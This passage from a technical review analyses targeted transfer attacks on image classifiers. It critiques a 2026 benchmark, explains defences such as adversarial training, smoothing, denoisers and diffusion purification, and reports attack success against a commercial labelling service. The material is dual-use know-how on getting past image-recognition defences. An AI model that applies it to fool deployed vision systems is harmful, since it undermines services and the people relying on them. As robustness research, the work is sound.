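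The calibrated loss fails on the surrogate as often as the logit loss, although cross-entropy with a moderate temperature should avoid these failures by pushing hardest against the competitors with the highest logits. The temperature may have been too high for the size of the surrogate's logits, in which case cross-entropy takes almost the same steps as the logit loss. A temperature of 5 was chosen for the old ResNet-50, and the stronger data augmentation behind the updated weights may well have made the logits smaller, as label smoothing does. The two losses could then give nearly identical results, including the same failures.

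The angle form would also fit this account, since it includes no competing class. The margin form is harder to reconcile, because it is unaffected by rescaling the logits and pushes strongly against the leading class whenever the target is about to overtake it.

All of this is conjecture, but an experimenter could easily test it by running cross-entropy at temperatures from 0.5 to 20 on both the old and the updated ResNet-50, with everything else fixed. If a lower temperature restores success on the updated surrogate and beats the logit loss on the victims, the benchmark used an unsuitable temperature. If no temperature does, calibration is less general than the 2023 results suggested.

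The surrogate failures also affect how the logit losses compare with other attacks. Among examples that fool the surrogate, the logit loss's average success rate on the victims could be as high as 25.5% (14.6 divided by 0.572), if every example that fools a victim also fools the surrogate. The same calculation gives 22.2% for object-based inputs, which lead the logit loss by seven points when all images are counted. It gives 25.4% for the calibrated loss, so this measure does not reveal a gain from calibration.

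### Do feature methods always beat logit methods?

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that alter intermediate features, such as clean feature mixup, fine-tuning and Po+Trip, consistently outperform methods that alter the final logits, such as the logit loss and its calibrated version.

Their results support this only for feature mixup. Fine-tuning does worse than the logit loss on all seven undefended victim models. On VGG-16, for example, its success rate is 11.5%, compared with 22.8% for the logit loss. Po+Trip's average success rate is less than half that of the logit loss. It also does not belong in the first group, because both its terms are functions of the logits.

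The result of fine-tuning depends on the loss that produced the starting example, so its low score does not show that it is useless. In the 2024 experiments by Zeng and colleagues, cross-entropy followed by the earlier form of fine-tuning still did much worse than the plain logit loss between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. If the benchmark also started from cross-entropy, its results are in the expected order. Fine-tuning's 97.3% success rate on the surrogate is consistent with such a start but does not prove it.

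### Agreement with other comparisons

The larger differences in the benchmark match earlier results. Clean feature mixup beats object-based inputs, and both beat the logit loss, as in Weng and colleagues' 2024 tests on sixteen networks. The logit loss beats Po+Trip, as it did in 2020 and 2023. M3D beats TTP by a wide margin, although the results for both generators may depend heavily on which target classes a test includes.

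Self-universality does not fit the pattern. It beat the logit loss by about four points in the 2025 comparison by Zeng and colleagues, but in the benchmark it averages 5.4%, about a third of the logit loss's rate. Wang and colleagues describe it as minimising cross-entropy, so the weak loss may have cancelled the benefit of the added crops. The same input method could rank quite differently with another loss or with random resizing.

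These agreements make the benchmark a reasonable guide to differences of 20 points or more. For differences of a few points, such as those between forms of calibration, a controlled comparison that changes only the loss is better evidence. The 2023 and 2024 papers contain many such comparisons, though the researchers were testing their own methods.

### What a comparison should fix and report

The simplest of Wang and colleagues' four recommendations is to save adversarial examples as image files before testing them. Some studies test floating-point images, which hold values such as 121.6 that an ordinary image file cannot store. Rounding these values should have little effect at the usual budget of 16 levels, since it changes a pixel by at most half a level. If the image starts with whole-number values and the attack uses a step size of 2, there is nothing to round. PNG preserves the rounded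 pixels exactly, but JPEG discards fine detail and can alter the perturbation much more than rounding does, so results from the two formats are not interchangeable.

They also recommend torchvision's current weights. Newer networks are more realistic victims, but changing the surrogate prevents direct comparison with several years of earlier results. The setting they suggest, "DEFAULT", selects whichever weights are the library's current default, so a paper should name the exact version. Reporting results on both the old and new weights would show whether an improvement depends on one set.

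They ask researchers to report how much computation each attack requires, because many recent methods compute gradients on several copies of an image in every iteration. An attack that uses ten copies for 300 iterations needs 3,000 gradient computations, ten times as many as an attack that uses one copy. Researchers can report this without capping the number of iterations, which Zhao and colleagues object to, if they run every attack until it stops improving. Running 300 iterations does not guarantee that an attack has stopped improving. In 2020, attacks using the logit loss were still improving after 100 iterations, and they may not have stopped by 300.

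Wang and colleagues advise comparing attacks within a category and studying how attacks from different categories work together. This would prevent some unfair comparisons, such as between a loss function and an ensemble. But their category of objective functions includes both losses, which replace one another, and methods such as feature mixup and fine-tuning, which can be added to any loss. The benchmark does not test combinations across categories. The easiest way to judge a loss is to swap it into an otherwise identical attack, as Weng and colleagues did with the normalised loss in 2024.

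## Targeted transfer against defended classifiers and a commercial service

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, four of the five defences kept the success rates of nearly all targeted attacks close to 0%, while the fifth was about as easy to fool as an undefended network. The attacks were not adapted to the defences, so the low rates are weak evidence about an attacker who knows which defence is in use. Older results vary even more, largely because "adversarially trained" can describe very different models.

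### How the defences work

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. For weights $\theta$, training images $x$ and labels $y$, it solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, a short attack on the current network finds perturbations $\delta$ that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Increasing $\varepsilon$, the size of perturbation allowed in training, protects against larger perturbations but usually makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs.

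Randomised smoothing (RS) classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

The network $f$ is usually trained on noisy images too. If the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, smoothing guarantees that no perturbation with Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$ give a guaranteed length of 1.16. A perturbation that uses the full budget of 16 on every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of 24.3 on the same scale. The guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in these tests, so experiments have to establish whether smoothing resists them.

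The other three defences in the benchmark clean the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) won the defence track of the 2017 competition that also supplied the standard 1,000 test images. Its designers found that a denoiser trained to restore pixels leaves small errors, which grow as they pass through the classifier's layers. They trained the denoiser $D$ to restore the classifier's features instead, by minimising

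$$\big\|\phi_l(D(x')) - \phi_l(x)\big\|_1$$

where $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$ and $\phi_l$ gives the features at a late layer. The training images came from existing attacks, so the denoiser learned to remove the patterns that those attacks produce.

The neural representation purifier (NRP) is trained against an inner attack that distorts an image's features on a separate pretrained network as much as it can, without using labels. The purifier learns to undo this distortion. It doesn't rely on existing attacks or on the classifier it will protect, and once trained, it can be placed in front of any classifier.

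Diffusion purification (DiffPure) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step. The defence first adds a moderate amount of noise,

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{a_\tau}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_\tau}\;\eta$$

and then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps to recover a clean picture. The constant $a_\tau$ falls as the amount of noise rises. There must be enough noise to drown the perturbation, but not so much that the object in the picture disappears as well.

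A different group of defences combines several small networks and trains them to have different weaknesses, to try to stop an example that fools one member from fooling the rest. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains the members to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. GAL, named after its gradient alignment loss, makes their gradients point in different directions. DVERGE slightly alters a photograph so that one member extracts the features of a different photograph from it, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label.

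### Targeted attacks on the benchmark's defences

The table shows targeted success rates from the benchmark, all with a perturbation budget of 16. The first seven attacks and OPS used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Adversarial training | RS | NRP | DiffPure | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32.6% |
| Calibrated loss ("Logit Margin") | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
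| Po+Trip | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Object-based inputs | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.6% |
| Clean feature mixup | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 54.2% |
| Everywhere scheme | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 56.3% |
| L2T | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 86.8% |
| M3D (generator) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 80.2% |
| OPS | 45.2% | 36.3% | 48.8% | 39.1% | 70.0% |

Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded a success rate of 0.3% on the adversarially trained classifier, 0.4% on smoothing or 2.9% on DiffPure. The highest rate on NRP was 3.5%, except for SVRE, an ensemble attack, which reached 18.1%. That result is odd because SVRE reached only 9.2% on ResNet-50 and no more than 7.7% on any of the transformers.

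HGD offered almost no protection. The logit loss and the calibrated loss both succeeded more often on HGD than on any of the seven undefended victims, where the logit loss's best rate was 24.7%. For the stronger attacks, HGD was about as easy to fool as the undefended convolutional networks. A likely reason is that the denoiser learned to remove the patterns of older attacks, and the classifier behind it is an ordinary one with no added robustness. A targeted attack that runs for 300 iterations with modern input transformations produces quite different patterns from the attacks available in 2017.

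On HGD, the plain logit loss scores 1.8 points higher than the calibrated one. Chance could easily produce a gap this size with 1,000 images and success rates near 30%. On the other four defences, both losses have success rates at or near zero, so these results can't show whether calibration helps against a defended classifier.

### Errors the attack didn't cause

Wang and colleagues also attacked the same defences without a target class. An attack succeeds under their published formula whenever the classifier's answer differs from the true label. The next table gives some of the untargeted success rates, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. MI means momentum and TI means gradient smoothing.

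| Defence | I-FGSM | MI | MI and TI | L2T | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.7% | 48.6% | 60.9% |
| RS | 26.2% | 27.4% | 32.5% | 39.6% | 69.4% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 58.5% | 56.6% | 80.2% | 92.5% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | 13.3% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 88.9% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 17.9% | 25.4% | 85.5% | 98.1% |

Plain I-FGSM's 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained classifier is misleading. The attack succeeds 7.5% of the time on ViT, which has no defence, but this gap doesn't show that adversarial training made the classifier much easier to attack. Scores on the adversarially trained classifier change little from one attack to another. Weak attacks nearly all score about 40%, and the lowest score for any attack is 38.4%.

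The obvious explanation is that the classifier already gets something like 38% of the unaltered images wrong. The formula counts these mistakes as successes, even though the attack did nothing to cause them. If $c$ is the error rate on unaltered images and $s$ the error rate after the attack, and every image that was wrong before is still wrong after it, then the attack has fooled a share

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

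of the images that the classifier originally got right. With $c = 38\%$, this gives about 3% for I-FGSM, 17% for L2T and 37% for OPS. These are rough estimates, since the benchmark's tables don't include an error rate for unaltered images. But the correction changes I-FGSM's result from a serious threat to almost nothing, so an untargeted rate on a defended model is hard to interpret without the clean error rate beside it.

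The same problem affects smoothing, where weak attacks score about 26%. It hardly matters for targeted attacks, because a classifier that mislabels 38% of unaltered images would output the assigned target by chance only about 0.04% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over the other 999 classes. Many of the 0.1% and 0.2% rates in the targeted table represent one or two images out of 1,000.

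### The OPS row

OPS averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. It is the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, but its targeted results on the defences are very hard to believe, because they imply that it succeeded more often against every defence than against any undefended network. It reached the target class 13.0% to 34.3% of the time on the seven undefended networks, while the published rates for the five defences are 36.3% to 70.0%.

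The figures for the adversarially trained classifier are also inconsistent with each other. Untargeted OPS raised the classifier's error rate from about 38% to 60.9%, so it pushed roughly 23% of all images into some wrong class. It is hard to see how the same method could push 45.2% of them into one particular wrong class.

The row would make sense if somebody had scored the defences with the formula for untargeted attacks. A targeted attack that had little effect on the adversarially trained classifier would then score slightly above 40% because of the classifier's own mistakes, which is consistent with the reported 45.2%. The rates on the undefended victims are too low to have been scored this way, so the mistake, if it is one, would affect only part of the row. This is an inference from the pattern of results, and rescoring the saved images against their target classes would settle it.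 Until then, the 45.2% isn't good evidence that a targeted attack can get past adversarial training.

### Purification removes the target but not always the damage

In the benchmark's recent tests of NRP and DiffPure, purification can look much more effective against targeted attacks than untargeted ones. After NRP purified L2T's images, the classifier assigned the target class to 2.7% of them in the targeted test but mislabelled 80.2% in the untargeted test. For DiffPure, the rates were 2.9% and 42.1%. The clean error rate can't account for much of the untargeted figures, since it is probably no higher than the 15.3% that one attack scored on NRP and the 8.7% that I-FGSM scored on DiffPure.

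The targeted and untargeted attacks produced different images, and the untargeted ones took 10 iterations instead of 300, so this isn't a direct measurement of what purification does to one image. Still, it makes sense that reaching the target class is more fragile. An untargeted attack succeeds even if purification removes most of the perturbation, as long as what remains puts the image in any wrong class. For a targeted attack, enough must remain for the target to outscore 999 other classes, including the true one, which purification helps restore.

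The type of pattern also affects transfer. Adding TI's smoothing to a momentum attack left its success on VGG-16 unchanged at 57.9% but raised it on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. Smoothed gradients produce coarser patterns, and the noise in DiffPure probably hides fine detail more effectively than broad shapes. Smoothing made little difference on NRP.

The targeted attacks may have been poorly suited to DiffPure. Zhao and colleagues note that TI was originally designed for attacking adversarially trained models, and that later work recommended a smaller kernel for ordinary ones. Targeted attacks have generally used the small kernel. These experiments did not tune any targeted attack to get through a purifier, so the near-zero success rates against DiffPure may partly reflect the use of a kernel chosen for undefended networks.

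### Two meanings of "adversarially trained"

The benchmark's near-zero success rates against adversarially trained models seem to conflict with the 2024 results of Weng and colleagues. Their best attack combined the normalised loss with truncated feature mixing. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reached the target class on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 82.1% of the time. The same attack succeeded 72.5% of the time on an undefended Inception-v3.

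That ResNet-50 was trained on perturbations with a length of at most 0.1, while an attack with a budget of 16 can make a perturbation more than 200 times as long. Slightly robust networks like this one are useful mainly as surrogates, and there is no reason to expect them to resist the standard attack.

In 2023, Weng and colleagues tested two older classifiers from the Inception family. One was trained on adversarial examples computed on itself, and the other on examples computed on several other networks. The second method, called ensemble adversarial training, directly prepares a classifier for transferred attacks. Both classifiers were trained on perturbations of up to 16 levels per pixel, the same limit as the attack. Across four surrogates, neither $T=5$ nor the margin form succeeded more than 1.3% of the time against either classifier.

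Both papers include the same attack from the same surrogate, which allows a fairly close comparison of the two kinds of adversarial training. The table gives targeted success rates for the logit loss with object-based inputs and a DenseNet-121 surrogate.

| Victim's architecture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.7% | 35.6% | 2024 |
| Inception-v3 | 53.5% | 0.4% | 2023 |
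| Inception-ResNet-v2 (ensemble adversarial training) | 38.3% | 0.7% | 2023 |

Training with tiny perturbations halved the attack's success on ResNet-50, while training with large ones nearly eliminated it on the two Inception networks. Perturbation size is the most obvious difference, but architecture and training method also differ, so size may not fully explain the results. The two papers' results on the ordinarily trained Inception networks are within two points of each other, which suggests that their attacks were set up similarly.

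Newer attacks haven't closed this gap. L2T, the most successful targeted attack on the 2026 benchmark's undefended victims, reached only 0.2% on the adversarially trained classifier. A paper that reports success on "an adversarially trained model" should give the norm and size of the training perturbations, because otherwise 82.1% and 0.2% look like contradictory findings about the same defence.

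### Ensembles trained to be diverse

In 2024, Weng and colleagues also attacked diverse ensembles on CIFAR-10. Each ensemble contained three small ResNets, and the surrogate was a ResNet-50. The baseline ensemble was trained normally. Every attack in the table except the last used the logit loss.

| Attack | Baseline | ADP | GAL | DVERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing | 76.3% | 55.8% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
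| Resizing and averaged nearby gradients | 94.4% | 82.3% | 24.3% | 31.3% |
| Resizing and clean feature mixup | 98.8% | 97.2% | 54.9% | 59.3% |
| Resizing and truncated feature mixing | 98.3% | 97.4% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| The same with the normalised loss | 98.5% | 97.9% | 62.0% | 71.0% |

GAL and DVERGE cut the simplest attack's success rate from 76.3% to about 14%, but attacks using feature mixup still succeeded well over half the time. Testing only random resizing would have made both defences look much stronger than they are. ADP gave little protection against anything but the simplest attack, perhaps because it makes the ensemble members disagree in their output probabilities without making them rely on different parts of the image.

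GAL and DVERGE train ensembles to reduce how often an example computed on one member fools the others, so their failure against an attacker who used none of the members is not very surprising. A perturbation made with feature mixup is likely to contain strong features of the target class that all three members still need to classify ordinary images. The attack is also easier with only ten classes.

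Calibration with the normalised loss added only 0.8 points on GAL and 1.1 on DVERGE, whereas removing the largest pattern from the mixed features had added 6.3 and 10.6.

### What a near-zero transfer rate shows

A transfer rate is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. L2T succeeded against HGD 86.8% of the time without being adapted to the defence, and an attacker who knows about the defence can do at least as well by running the same attack, so HGD isn't robust. A rate near zero wouldn't show that a defence is robust, because a better-informed attacker might do much better.

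In 2018, the year HGD was published, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini reduced its accuracy to 0% using an existing kind of attack, with full access to both the denoiser and the classifier. A denoiser is another neural network, so an attacker who has a copy can treat the denoiser and classifier as one model and follow its gradient in the usual way. The same approach works in principle on NRP.

Random defences such as smoothing and DiffPure take more effort to attack because the gradient changes with every draw of the noise, so the attacker has to average over many draws. DiffPure also makes the attacker work backwards through a long series of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. An attack can therefore fail because its gradients are poor, even when a suitable adversarial image exists. Zhao and colleagues point out that attackers broke some advanced defences just by running more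 iterations.

An attacker may not need to know the exact defence. With one exception among the generators and ensembles, whose surrogates varied, the targeted tests used an ordinary ResNet-50, which learns different features from a robust classifier. DRA, an untargeted method in the benchmark, first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. It made the adversarially trained classifier mislabel 70.8% of images, the smoothing defence 85.7% and DiffPure 75.3%. Even after allowing for errors on clean images, these rates are far higher than L2T's with an unmodified surrogate. The benchmark has no targeted version of DRA. Earlier evidence that attacks transfer better between two adversarially trained classifiers is another reason to test targeted attacks with robust surrogates before attributing a near-zero success rate entirely to the defence.

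An attack that fails on all 1,000 images could still have a true success rate as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 submitted images would produce about 30 successes.

The low rates still show that an attacker with an ordinary surrogate and a standard method will very rarely make a classifier with substantial adversarial training output a chosen label, and many real attackers may know how to do no more than that. To claim general robustness, a defender would need either a guarantee that covers the attack's perturbation budget or tests by people who designed their attack around the defence.

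### Tests on Google Cloud Vision

Three groups have tried targeted examples on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and defences are unknown. All three tested 100 images per attack and judged success more loosely than in the ImageNet experiments.

Zhao and colleagues set the criteria for judging attacks on the commercial service in 2020. The service returned at most ten labels for an image, each with a confidence score of 50% or more. These scores are not probabilities and don't add up to 1. A targeted attack succeeded if the target class appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted one succeeded if the true class was missing from it. The service's labels don't match the 1,000 ImageNet classes exactly, so the researchers treated classes with similar meanings as the same, which leaves some room for judgement.

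They computed the examples on an ensemble of four convolutional networks. Weng and colleagues followed the same procedure in 2023 on a new random set of images.

| Loss | Year | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2020 | 7% | 51% |
| Po+Trip | 2020 | 8% | 44% |
| Logit loss | 2020 | 18% | 51% |
| Logit loss | 2023 | 16% | 51% |
| $T=5$ | 2023 | 15% | 53% |
| Margin form | 2023 | 12% | 42% |

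Calibration brought no visible benefit here, but 100 images are too few to rank the three losses from 2023. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 24% for the logit loss's 16% success rate, and from about 7% to 20% for the margin form's 12%. Testing both losses on the same images makes the comparison a little more sensitive, but not enough to rank them. Even if the margin form succeeded only on images where the logit loss also did, the two would differ on just four images, all in favour of the logit loss, and two equally good losses would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The success counts for the logit loss and $T=5$ differ by a single image.

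The logit loss's lead over cross-entropy in 2020, 18% against 7%, is more convincing and is consistent with the results on ImageNet classifiers.

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues used the same rule for matches but computed their examples on a single surrogate, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with very small perturbations. Adding the everywhere scheme raised the success rate of the logit loss from 6% to 11% and that of clean feature mixup from 26% to 47%.

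The increase from 26% to 47% is too large to be due to chance, but the increase from 6% to 11% is only five images and could be. The logit loss's fall from 16% in 2023 to 6% in 2025 is not evidence that the service became more robust, because the earlier examples were made with four surrogates and the later ones with one. Google may also have changed the model in the meantime. The 47% is not comparable with a targeted success rate on ImageNet, because a match here can be any of up to ten labels, while on ImageNet the target has to come first.
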